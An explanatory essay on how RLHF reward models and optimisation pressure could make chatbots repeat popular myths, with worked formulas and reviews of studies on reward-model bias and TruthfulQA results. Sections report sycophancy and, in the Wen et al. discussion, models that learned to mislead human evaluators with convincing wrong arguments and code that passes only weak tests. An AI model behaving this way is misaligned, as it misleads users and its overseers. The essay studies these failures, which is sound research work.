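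One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". On 27 prompts that asked for something good, the Llama reward models ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, and the Gemma reward models did the same for words about relationships. On 27 prompts that asked for something bad, such as "the worst thing ever", the pattern reversed. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying pretrained models gave to those words, before any preference training.

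They then trained their own reward models with identical labels and settings, changing only the starting model. With about 77,000 preferences, the difference between the reward models was largest at the start, narrowed, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without disappearing. The Llama and Gemma reward models became close only with roughly 100,000 preferences or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. A pair of reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though that team had used a technique designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

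This provides a second route from the text to the training objective. In the chain of conditions set out earlier, a myth reaches the reward model through raters who believe it. But a reward model might also start out giving higher scores to the claim that cracking knuckles causes arthritis because the claim appeared so often in its training text. Even if every rater knew the claim was false, a few labels about knuckles might not correct those scores. Training would then reward the myth even though no rater believed it.

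However, Christian and colleagues demonstrated inheritance only for values, not for factual myths. No answer to a question about the greatest thing ever is correct, so labels that favour accuracy would do little to change a reward model's preference for "Love" or "Freedom". Those labels would do more to counter a preference for the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis. Pretraining text also contains corrections of myths, and the results on TruthfulQA suggest that models can use them. An inherited leaning might therefore favour the correction on some myths and the error on others.

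### Errors that raters don't make

Reward models also develop preferences that their raters don't share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite ordinary answers to exaggerate one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores from four reward models. The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of the evaluations, while random choices would disagree about half the time.

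The rate was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, but about 15 percent for list formatting, which people also liked. These pairs deliberately isolate weaknesses, so the average doesn't measure the error rate in everyday use. They also differed in style, not truth, so the experiment doesn't show that reward models prefer myths.

The training labels are part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4 percent of the time, possibly because expert answers contain more technical terms and also tend to be better. The reward models seem to have learned from this modest association to favor jargon itself. Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12 on average) but clearly positively with reward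 (+0.36).

Such a habit could produce a reward gap on a myth that no rater believes. If a chatbot's usual warning is vague ("frequent cracking may affect your joints over time") and its usual correction is specific, a reward model that favours vagueness would score the warning higher, even when every rater had chosen the correction. For a different myth, the warning might be the more specific answer, and the same habit would favour the correction. Before attributing a positive gap to misconceptions, researchers would therefore need to check that raters' labels for that myth also favour the false answer.

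Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the conflicts by adding training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost. The average conflict rate fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and it fell most for vagueness and jargon. For flattery, the rate rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. The original reward models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did, and the extra examples pushed them further from the human majority.

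## When optimisation makes the error more common

A reward gap has no effect until a chatbot is trained on the rewards. How much more often the chatbot then repeats a myth depends on the size of the gap, how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, and how often the chatbot repeated the myth before.

### Reward minus a penalty

In its standard form, RLHF looks for the chatbot that makes this quantity as large as possible:

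average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base model

The base model here has normally been trained with supervised fine-tuning as well as text prediction. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / base probability) over the answers the chatbot now gives. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the chatbot gives more answers that the base model rarely gave.

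Without the penalty, the chatbot would do best by always giving the answer with the highest reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate this with raters who prefer one answer to another by 51 to 49 percent. An accurate reward model would score the preferred answer slightly higher, and the chatbot would never give the other.

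A larger optimisation pressure, β, weakens the penalty and so means a stronger push towards reward. Many papers, including the one by Xiao and colleagues, multiply the distance by β instead of dividing by it. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a small value means a strong push.

The best possible chatbot has a simple formula. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This requires the reward minus (1/β) × ln(new probability / base probability) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives:

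new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training can make a rare answer common, but an answer the base model would never give still has a probability of zero.

### The warning against the correction

Suppose a chatbot has only two answers to the knuckle question, the warning about arthritis and the correction. Dividing the formula for the warning by the formula for the correction removes Z:

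new odds of the myth = base odds of the myth × e^(β × gap)

The odds are the probability of the warning divided by the probability of the correction. In the pool with 60 percent believers, the gap was +0.49. If the base model gives the warning 30 percent of the time, its odds are 0.43. A β of 3 multiplies these odds by e^1.47, or about 4.35, raising them to 1.86. The chatbot then gives the warning 65 percent of the time.

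The penalty stops the increase at 65 percent. If the correction has a reward of 0 and the warning has a reward of 0.49, reward minus penalty is 0.15 for a chatbot that still gives the warning 30 percent of the time, 0.23 for one that gives it 65 percent of the time, and 0.09 for one that always gives it.

The table shows how often the trained chatbot would give the warning from different starting points. The negative gap comes from the pool with 30 percent believers.

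| Warning before training | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.49 | 41% | 65% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | +0.49 | 2% | 4% | 10% | 58% |
| 30% | −0.36 | 23% | 13% | 7% | 1% |
| 99% | −0.36 | 99% | 97% | 94% | 73% |

Misinformed raters do little harm to a model that already answers correctly, unless the optimisation pressure is strong. At β = 1 they would raise the myth's share of answers from 1 to about 1.6 percent, and the chatbot would still answer correctly 98 percent of the time. The last row shows the opposite case, where the base model almost always repeats the myth and raters who tend to favour the correction need a lot of pressure to change it.

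In this simple case, taking logarithms separates the contributions of the text and the ratings, because it turns the multiplication into addition. The new log-odds of the myth are the base log-odds plus β × gap. For the 30 percent model at β = 3, that is −0.85 + 1.47 = +0.62. The training before preference training favoured the correction, but the reward outweighed it and made the myth more likely. For the 1 percent model, the sum is −4.60 + 1.47 = −3.13, so the correction remains more likely.

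The two numbers do not cleanly separate the sources of error. Supervised fine-tuning shaped the first number, so it reflects the people who wrote example answers as well as the web. The second can include leanings that the reward model picked up from its own pretraining text. Still, the sum shows that a chatbot can repeat a myth because either number is large, or because both moderately favour the myth.

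### How strong the push is in practice

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically multiply the distance by a number between 0.01 and 0.1. This corresponds to a β of 10 to 100 here, well above most of the table. In the paper's example, 80 percent of raters prefer one of two answers. With a β of 10 and a base model that gives both answers equally often, the chatbot would give the popular one 99.9999 percent of the time. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses no separate reward model.

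At such optimisation pressure, a modest majority of labels for the warning in the knuckle example would raise the share of answers that give it from 30 to 98 percent. A modest majority for the correction would almost eliminate the warning.

Actual training probably stops well short of this. The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limits on computing power and on the model itself keep deployed systems from reaching it. Developers can also stop training early, but Xiao and colleagues point out that this can't fully remove the bias, because training still moves toward the same end point. The lower values of β in the table can illustrate training that stops partway, but they aren't estimates of it.

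There is some evidence that trained models concentrate on popular answers. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often assigned a probability above 99 percent to the dominant opinion on a question. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for very short stories about a doctor, it kept reusing the same name.

Both teams propose training methods that would preserve minority answers, up to the point where the chatbot gives each answer in proportion to raters' preferences. This is appealing for matters of taste but has mixed effects on myths. If 60 percent of raters believed the myth, a chatbot that matched them would give the arthritis warning 62 percent of the time instead of nearly always. If 30 percent believed it, the chatbot would give the warning 41 percent of the time, whereas ordinary training under strong pressure would nearly eliminate it. Slocum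 and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that when raters disagree because of random error, favouring the majority removes noise much as a vote would.

### Many answers instead of two

A chatbot can word a warning or a correction in countless ways, and their rewards differ. The first theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove covers this case. Let *g* be 1 when an answer confirms the myth and 0 when it doesn't. Then:

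change in the average of *g* = Cov(*g*, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the answers the base model gives. It is positive when myth-confirming answers tend to have larger values of e^(β × reward) than the others, and in exactly those cases training makes the myth more common. For a yes-or-no feature like this one, the formula becomes:

change in the myth's share = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / Z

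Here *p* is the myth's share before training, *m*₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among the myth-confirming answers, and *m*₀ is the same average among the correcting ones. In the two-answer case at β = 3, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (4.35 − 1) / 2.00 = 0.35, the rise from 30 to 65 percent.

The factor *p* × (1 − *p*) is largest when the base model is evenly divided and zero when it always gives the same answer. It is 0.21 for a model that repeats the myth 30 percent of the time and about 0.01 for one that repeats it 1 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is little amplification when the base model is confident in its own knowledge. That holds under weak or moderate pressure, but under strong pressure *m*₁ can grow large enough to overcome a small *p*, which is how 1 percent became 58 percent in the table.

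When β is small, the change is roughly β × *p* × (1 − *p*) × gap, and only the average rewards matter. For the 30 percent model at β = 1, this approximation gives a rise of 10 points, compared with an exact rise of 11. The reward gap is therefore a useful summary of what training will do, at least at first.

An average over many prompts can hide an increase in individual myths. Suppose a base model repeats each of ten myths 30 percent of the time, and the gap is +0.49 for two of them and −0.36 for the other eight. At β = 3 the overall rate falls from 30 to 23 percent, so the chatbot would score better on a benchmark even though it now repeats two of the myths more than twice as often.

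### Rare answers with very high rewards

As β grows, e^(β × reward) depends increasingly on the highest-scoring answers, so the gap in average reward can wrongly predict which answers optimisation will favour. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which myth-confirming answers have the higher average reward, so weak optimisation favours them, but stronger optimisation favours corrections because a few of them score very highly.

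The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 95 percent of warnings have a reward of 0 and the other 5 percent are superbly written and have a reward of 3. The average reward for warnings is then 0.85 lower than for corrections, and raters would choose the correction in about 70 percent of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the base model gives a warning 30 percent of the time, training with β = 1 lowers this to 24 percent. But β = 2 raises it to 55 percent and β = 3 to 90 percent, and at β = 3 nearly all the warnings are the superbly written kind.

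So raters who usually choose the truth aren't a complete safeguard. Preference labels might include very few comparisons with the superb warning, because the base model gives it only 1.5 percent of the time, and an audit of average rewards wouldn't reveal the problem. Whether real rewards behave like this needs testing, but it is plausible. Shapira and colleagues plotted the rewards of agreeing and correcting answers for three random prompts and found that the distributions were skewed to varying degrees.

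### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without changing the chatbot, and N has the same role as β. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N multiplies each answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the base model's answers that score no higher than that answer. With N = 4, the top answer becomes four times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely. With N = 16, the middle answer almost disappears.

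The theorem for best-of-N is similar to the one for RLHF. Best-of-N changes the average of any feature by N times the feature's covariance with U^(N−1), where U is an answer's quantile in the reward ranking. It therefore makes a myth more common when myth-confirming answers are over-represented near the top of the ranking.

In best-of-N sampling, unlike in RLHF, the size of the score gap between the warning and the correction has no direct effect. If every warning scores higher than every correction, whether by 0.01 or by 5, the chatbot gives the correction only when all N samples are corrections. If the base model gives the warning 30 percent of the time, the chatbot would give it 76 percent of the time with N = 4 and 99.7 percent with N = 16. A starting rate of 1 percent would rise to 47 percent with N = 64. If the corrections score higher instead, N = 4 would reduce the 30 percent rate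 to below 1 percent.

Real rewards overlap, so the effect is usually less abrupt. But rare answers are still likely to appear when N is large. When Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 answers to each prompt, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand had a 98 percent chance of appearing at least once.

### Testing what the gap predicts

Shapira and colleagues then measured reward gaps in practice, using questions from sources including TruthfulQA, the trivia set TriviaQA and a set of algebra problems. In some prompts the user adds an opinion, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In others, the user replies to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

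For each prompt, a model wrote 128 answers, 64 when told to support whatever the user had said and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first and correct the user. Three small open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored every answer.

The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. It differed little between the three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

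The reward therefore favoured the correction on most prompts. A reward model that couldn't tell the two kinds of answer apart would favour the correction only about half the time, so these models had learned something about which answers deserve reward. But optimisation would still push towards the error on a third or more of the prompts, which is a lot.

The results provide less evidence about popular myths. The rate was similar across the question sets, even though TruthfulQA questions often involve common misconceptions and TriviaQA questions mostly don't. If raters' shared beliefs were the main cause of positive gaps, the rate should have been higher on TruthfulQA. This suggests that these reward models were mainly responding to agreement, or to the way agreeing answers are written.

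Shapira and colleagues raise the second possibility. Answers written to support a user may sound warmer and more assured, and the team didn't control for length or tone. Also, one of the listed templates, which covers about a fifth of the prompts, has the user suggest the correct answer. If the team used it as printed, agreeing with the user on those prompts was not an error.

The team tested whether the gaps predict behaviour. They sorted the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, then applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one.

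This is partly expected, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winning answers. But the gap was measured on answers that another model had been instructed to write, and it still predicted the results for answers produced without such instructions. A developer could therefore use it as a practical warning sign before training begins. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, but they haven't tested the penalty.

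The team also compared the fine-tuned model with a version that had been through RLHF, and the RLHF version was more sycophantic. Both were ready-made public models, so the comparison can't show that the gaps the team had measured caused the difference.

The user expresses a view in all of these prompts, so applying the result to a neutral question, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, is an inference. The theorems still apply, because they cover any prompt and any feature of an answer. But the 30 to 40 percent figure doesn't, because a neutral question contains no opinion for an answer to agree with. The neutral figure would be easy to measure, since the dataset includes a neutral version of each question and the team could have scored myth-confirming and correcting answers to those in the same way.

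### More convincing without being more correct

Optimisation might also raise errors by making the model better at making any wrong answer look right, rather than by having it repeat myths that raters already believe. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reading questions and programming problems, which don't depend on popular beliefs.

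For the reading task, a model from Meta's Llama 2 family had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The team trained it with RLHF in two ways, using either a reward model trained on human judgements of such arguments or one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people tend to check programs with a couple of simple tests.

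People then judged work the models had produced before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
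|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases, the share of correct answers barely changed. The paper's headline figure for reading (first row) is a 24.1-point rise in how often people accepted a wrong answer. For programming (last row), the rise was 18.3 points.

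The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence, or started by arguing for one answer and finished by arguing for the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented fitted them. The programs became harder to read but less likely to fail the tests people thought of.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers, accuracy improved and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after the original training. This contrast appears to support the objective explanation, because the same models misled people more when the reward was a flawed substitute for correctness.

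### A missing passage

A later re-examination gives good reason to doubt the reading result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had planned to build on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that they reproduced its training results but noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Before this training, the fine-tuned model already chose B in 88.5 percent of cases.

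They found two serious faults in the code. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not tell which answer was right and could only reward arguments that sounded plausible. The model being trained did receive the passage, but the code cut it off so early that, according to a check with GPT-4o, the remaining text did not settle the question in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. In those cases, the model could do little but guess and then argue for that guess.

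Chandna and colleagues repeated the training but gave both models the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2, which can't take in enough text, with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering rather than after. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during RLHF, whereas the original model had stayed at around 50 percent, which is chance level.

Restoring the full passages explains most of the gain in accuracy, but not why accuracy stopped falling as the reward rose. When the team cut the passages again but kept the other improvements, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. That change must have come from the new model or the new instructions, which the team didn't test separately.

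The original team replied that the missing passage was part of the design, because they wanted flawed supervision and people with little time can't check every answer against a long text either. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they had never instructed or directly rewarded the model to deceive anyone.

The point about hurried raters is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the paper's broader claim. Wen and colleagues presented their experiment as a standard RLHF procedure and contrasted it with studies that had set out to produce misleading models. A developer who wanted correct answers about a passage would give the passage to both the answering model and the reward model. Their appendix omits the passage from the reward model's listed inputs, but it also omits it from the answering model's, so readers could hardly have noticed that only the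 answering model was given it.

In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so they haven't shown how often people would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. They also retrained only the version that used general human preferences. The headline figure of 24.1 points came from the other reading version, which they didn't retrain but expect to have the same problem because its reward model didn't see the passage either.

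They didn't retrain the programming models, but they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might explain some of the dense, unreadable code. They would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming effect, so the 18.3-point rise is better supported than the reading results.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object to using this experiment to estimate how often ordinary RLHF leads models to act on that incentive.

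For popular myths, the repaired experiment is probably the closer comparison. A reward model has no information about the events of a story it wasn't given, but its training data mentions knuckle-cracking many times, corrections included. In the repaired experiment, where the information was available, training against a reward learned from people's preferences made the model more accurate. But people don't have common misconceptions about obscure short stories, so the evaluators had no shared error for the reward model to learn. With a myth, the training data contains both the correct answer and the popular mistake, and the sign of the gap depends on which of them the labels trained the reward model to score higher.

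## Whether preference-trained models repeat more myths

The last condition in the chain is that a chatbot repeats myths more often after preference training than before. In the best-known cases, however, scores on TruthfulQA rose when companies introduced RLHF. They should have fallen if raters' misconceptions generally had this effect.

### TruthfulQA scores before and after RLHF

The most detailed comparison comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's GPT-3 after each stage of the training that turned it into InstructGPT. The table shows their 2022 results for the largest models. Each test question came after six ordinary example questions and answers.

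| Stage (175 billion parameters) | True | True and informative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, text prediction only | 28.4% | 25.1% | 71.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% | 48.5% |
| After RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% | 24.5% |
| After RLHF with text prediction mixed in | 71.2% | 68.9% | 28.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced false answers mostly by making the model evasive, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only two percentage points. Nearly all the gain in such answers came during RLHF. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, because misinformed raters should have done the most damage during RLHF.

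Lin and colleagues had filtered some of the questions against GPT-3, which lowered its score, but the improvement was only a couple of points smaller on the unfiltered questions.

The last row of the table is the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues mixed some text prediction back into its training because RLHF alone had lowered the model's scores on several unrelated tests. The mixture made the largest model slightly less truthful and affected the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, much more. The smallest model gave true answers 55 percent of the time after RLHF alone but 30 percent with the mixture, just below the 31 percent of a GPT-3 model of the same size. Perhaps more training on web text brought back the web's errors, as the data explanation would suggest. The mixture may also have kept the small model closer to GPT-3 in every respect, including the myths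 it repeated.

According to the paper's appendix, these scores came from models trained to grade answers. Lin and colleagues found that their own automatic grader was strongly biased towards calling long answers informative, so the 75.2 percent figure may be too high. But human judges also found clear progress. In an appendix on newer models, Lin and colleagues report that InstructGPT did much better than GPT-3 but remained well behind the human participant.

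Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found similar results the same year using the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which leaves less room for evasion. RLHF raised the scores of their large models, and the gain grew with model size. Their training had no supervised fine-tuning stage, so example answers can't explain the gain. Bai and colleagues still saw a lot of room for improvement and did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

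Lin and colleagues extended the multiple-choice trend in a straight line and calculated that an InstructGPT model would score only 48 percent even with 10²⁰ parameters, more than 500 million times as many as GPT-3. Actual progress was faster, as they had expected.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better at TruthfulQA than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but far better after RLHF. On multiple-choice exam questions, by contrast, the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average. RLHF therefore probably taught GPT-4 few new facts, and more likely changed which answer the model gave when it had learned both a popular saying and the truth. In one published example, GPT-4 correctly answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks.

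GPT-4 may have done better on TruthfulQA after RLHF because it had seen some of the answers. OpenAI didn't check whether the RLHF data included the benchmark's questions. RLHF also made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it was right.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found the opposite. It tested open models on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and reported that accuracy fell by 25 percent on average. If this is a relative fall, a model that scored 30 percent would drop to about 22, which may be why the paper calls the decrease slight in a caption. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the fall, so raters' comparisons can explain only the smaller part.

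Model size might explain some of the conflict. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on a range of ordinary tests but raised larger models' scores, and only the smallest InstructGPT model became slightly less truthful.

### Whether the higher scores rule out the hypothesis

The higher scores are strong evidence against the idea that raters' misconceptions make preference-trained models repeat myths more often overall. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower idea that raters reinforce only some myths.

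Bai and colleagues presume that the improvement is related to their instruction to reward honesty. A company that gave no such instruction might have seen a smaller gain. But telling raters to value truth improves a model only if they can usually recognise it, so anyone who defends the hypothesis this way concedes that the raters were fairly well informed about the answers they judged. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first, and false answers still halved during RLHF.

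A better defence is that the raters may have judged very few myths. Only about 4,000 of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model were open questions, and most of those probably did not involve popular misconceptions. The reward model could have learned to favour accuracy from ordinary facts, then favoured it on myths that no rater had seen. The higher scores would then be weak evidence of what happens when people who believe a myth judge answers about it, though they would also suggest that such judgements were rare in practice.

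Models can also become more truthful without help from raters. The appendix by Lin and colleagues includes Gopher, whose developers selected its training text more strictly for high-quality and scientific sources. It also includes an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it always had a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without this training, Anthropic's models became less truthful as they grew, as GPT-3 had, but with it the largest ones began to improve. Some of the gain from RLHF may similarly come from a model learning to answer as a careful assistant would, which doesn't require raters to know the facts about arthritis.

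The gain may also come from evasive answers, which count as true on TruthfulQA. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward humility about what can be known, and they suspect this taught the model to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately.

The largest model trained with RLHF alone gave true answers 94 percent of the time when the prompt also told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, but only 59 percent of its answers were both true and informative. With the ordinary prompt, the grader classed almost none of its true answers as uninformative. Evasion therefore explains little of the gain in the table, unless the grader mistook long hedges for information.

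The choice of myths in TruthfulQA probably makes the results look better. The researchers needed a source for the right answer to each question. Raters may have read such sources, and the models' training text almost certainly included many of them. A mistaken belief that few people have corrected in print is less likely to appear in a benchmark, and raters would also be least likely to notice it.

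Finally, the average can improve even if some myths become more common. GPT-3 gave true answers to about 232 of the 817 questions, and InstructGPT to about 582. That is a net gain of about 350, but the totals do not show how many answers changed from true to false, which could be anywhere from zero to 232. The number is probably small, but even 40 such changes would support the narrower hypothesis if they concerned the myths that most raters believed.

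The published comparisons between training stages give only totals, so researchers can't identify those questions from them. Lin and colleagues broke down the results of the largest GPT-3 by category and found that it was less truthful than the human participant in almost all of them. Even a category breakdown for each training stage would be too coarse, because a category such as health mixes myths that most people believe with myths that hardly anyone believes. Researchers would need the answers to each question before and after RLHF, along with the number of raters who believed each myth.

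### What happened while Claude 2 was in training

Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy repeatedly during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, so they could see it change as training went on. They used three measures:

- feedback sycophancy, or how much more positive the model's comments on a piece of writing are when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it
- answer sycophancy, or how far the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA shifts when the user hesitantly suggests or rejects an answer
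- mimicry sycophancy, or how often the model goes along with a user who credits a famous poem to the wrong poet

They also tested best-of-N sampling, using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from the helpful-only version of Claude 1.3. In an appendix, they repeated the training measurements on an older Anthropic model with a different reward model.

| Form of sycophancy | Best-of-N, Claude 2's reward model | Training of Claude 2 | Training of the older model |
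|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No fall reported | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Mimicry fell in one procedure and rose in the other, though both used the same reward model, so the reward model's preferences can't be the whole explanation. The two procedures started from different models, and reinforcement learning also depends on which prompts developers include.

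Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that text prediction and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. They add that training with a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it. On this account, part of the problem with the preference labels is that they failed to remove an existing habit. Misconceptions could persist in the same way. If raters believed that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, their labels might not make the model repeat the warning more often, but they would do little to discourage it.

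Answer sycophancy is the closest of the three measures to repeating a popular myth, because some of its questions come from TruthfulQA. It rose in one training run but apparently not in the other, which is weak evidence either way. The mimicry test doesn't involve a shared misconception. In one example, the user credits John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, a mistake that a whole pool of raters is unlikely to share.

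The user expresses a view in all three tests, so the tests don't measure how often models repeat myths when asked neutral questions. They do show that a model that answers a neutral question well may answer it worse once the user expresses a view. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants in 2023 and found that accuracy fell by up to 27 percent when the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

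### Popular myths in newer models

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from Koopman and Zuccon (2025), *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*. They asked four models to judge as true or false 50 statements from a book that debunks popular psychology, such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality. When the prompt gave no hint of the user's opinion, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8 percent of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22 percent and GPT-4o accepted 24 percent. They compared these results with human figures of 51 and 63 percent from a study of psychology students.

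If these models had simply absorbed the beliefs of people like the students, they should have accepted around half of the 50 myths or more. They accepted between 4 and 12. All four models had been through the later stages of training, and Koopman and Zuccon didn't test the base versions, so we can't tell from this result which stage of training kept the number low.

Scores on the test may also overstate the models' knowledge. Every statement on the list counted as false, so a model that tended to answer "false" when unsure would do well without knowing much psychology. But a few of the supposed myths are debatable, including the statement that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm. A model that accepted one of those wasn't necessarily repeating a popular error.

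Koopman and Zuccon also varied the prompts. The models generally accepted more myths when the user began with "I truly believe" than when the user claimed to be very sceptical. In another version, the prompt included a short argument for the myth that a language model had written on request. Llama 3.3 accepted 65 percent of these myths, Gemini 51 percent and GPT-4o 41 percent, while Llama 4 accepted 4 percent. So although the first three models accepted few myths when given the question alone, they did not firmly reject them.

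In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) ran a much larger test that separates neutral questions from those that take a false claim for granted. They used about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge, and put each claim to the models in five ways. For example, one false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. The neutral version asked the model to verify this. In a mildly leading version, the user mentioned having heard it, and in a stronger one, the user called it widely accepted and asked for evidence. The last two asked for an article or report confirming it.

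The table gives the percentage of false claims that four of the models rejected with step-by-step reasoning turned on. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of about 400.

| Model | Neutral question | User has heard the claim | User calls it widely accepted | User demands a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 79% | 76% | 59% |
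| GPT-5 Mini | 79% | 71% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79% | 71% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79% | 69% | 63% | 30% |

Even the mildest hint that the user believed the claim lowered the rejection rate by 5 to 10 points. Demanding a report usually lowered it much more, but writing a one-sided report on request is different from endorsing the claim when asked about it.

The same hints made the models more accurate on true claims. GPT-5 Mini accepted 69 percent of true claims when the question was neutral and 78 percent when the user called the claim widely accepted. So the models moved towards the user's view whether it was right or wrong, as sycophancy predicts. A myth learned from raters would also show up in answers to neutral questions.

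On those neutral questions, the four models failed to reject between 16 and 21 percent of the false claims. These figures don't measure how often the models repeat popular myths, because about four-fifths of the claims came from a game in which people wrote statements based on Wikipedia to fool others. Few people hold firm beliefs about details such as which side of the Nile the Sphinx is on. GPT-5 Mini also failed to accept 31 percent of the true claims when asked neutrally, which suggests that it often lacked the information to answer. Sathyanathan and colleagues ran these tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

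Turning on reasoning generally helped the models reject false claims, but only slightly. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, and the reasoning behind them. In 43 percent, the model had picked out supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts. Half of the sample came from requests for an article or report, which invite a one-sided answer. Still, a model that leaves out contrary evidence has presumably come across some, so in these cases the error probably comes more from trying to please the user than from a false belief learned from the training text or the raters.

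## Changing one part at a time to find the cause

If a chatbot repeats a myth more often after preference training, its developer will want to know whether the training text or the raters are the bigger problem. The natural test is to change one, leave the other alone and measure how much less often the chatbot repeats the myth. The developer can first work through this test on paper, using the optimisation formula.

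### Two models and two pools of raters

Suppose one base model warns of arthritis in 30 percent of its answers to the knuckle question, and another does so in 1 percent. Each goes through preference training at β = 3, once with raters whose labels produce a reward gap of +0.49 and once with raters whose labels produce a gap of −0.36. The table shows the share of answers that contain the warning after training.

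| Base model | Raters favour the myth (+0.49) | Raters favour the correction (−0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| Warns 30% of the time | 65% | 13% |
| Warns 1% of the time | 4% | 0.3% |

Changing the raters removes 52 percentage points with the first model but less than 4 with the second. A developer who had only one of these models would conclude either that the raters were the main problem or that they hardly mattered, depending on which model it was.

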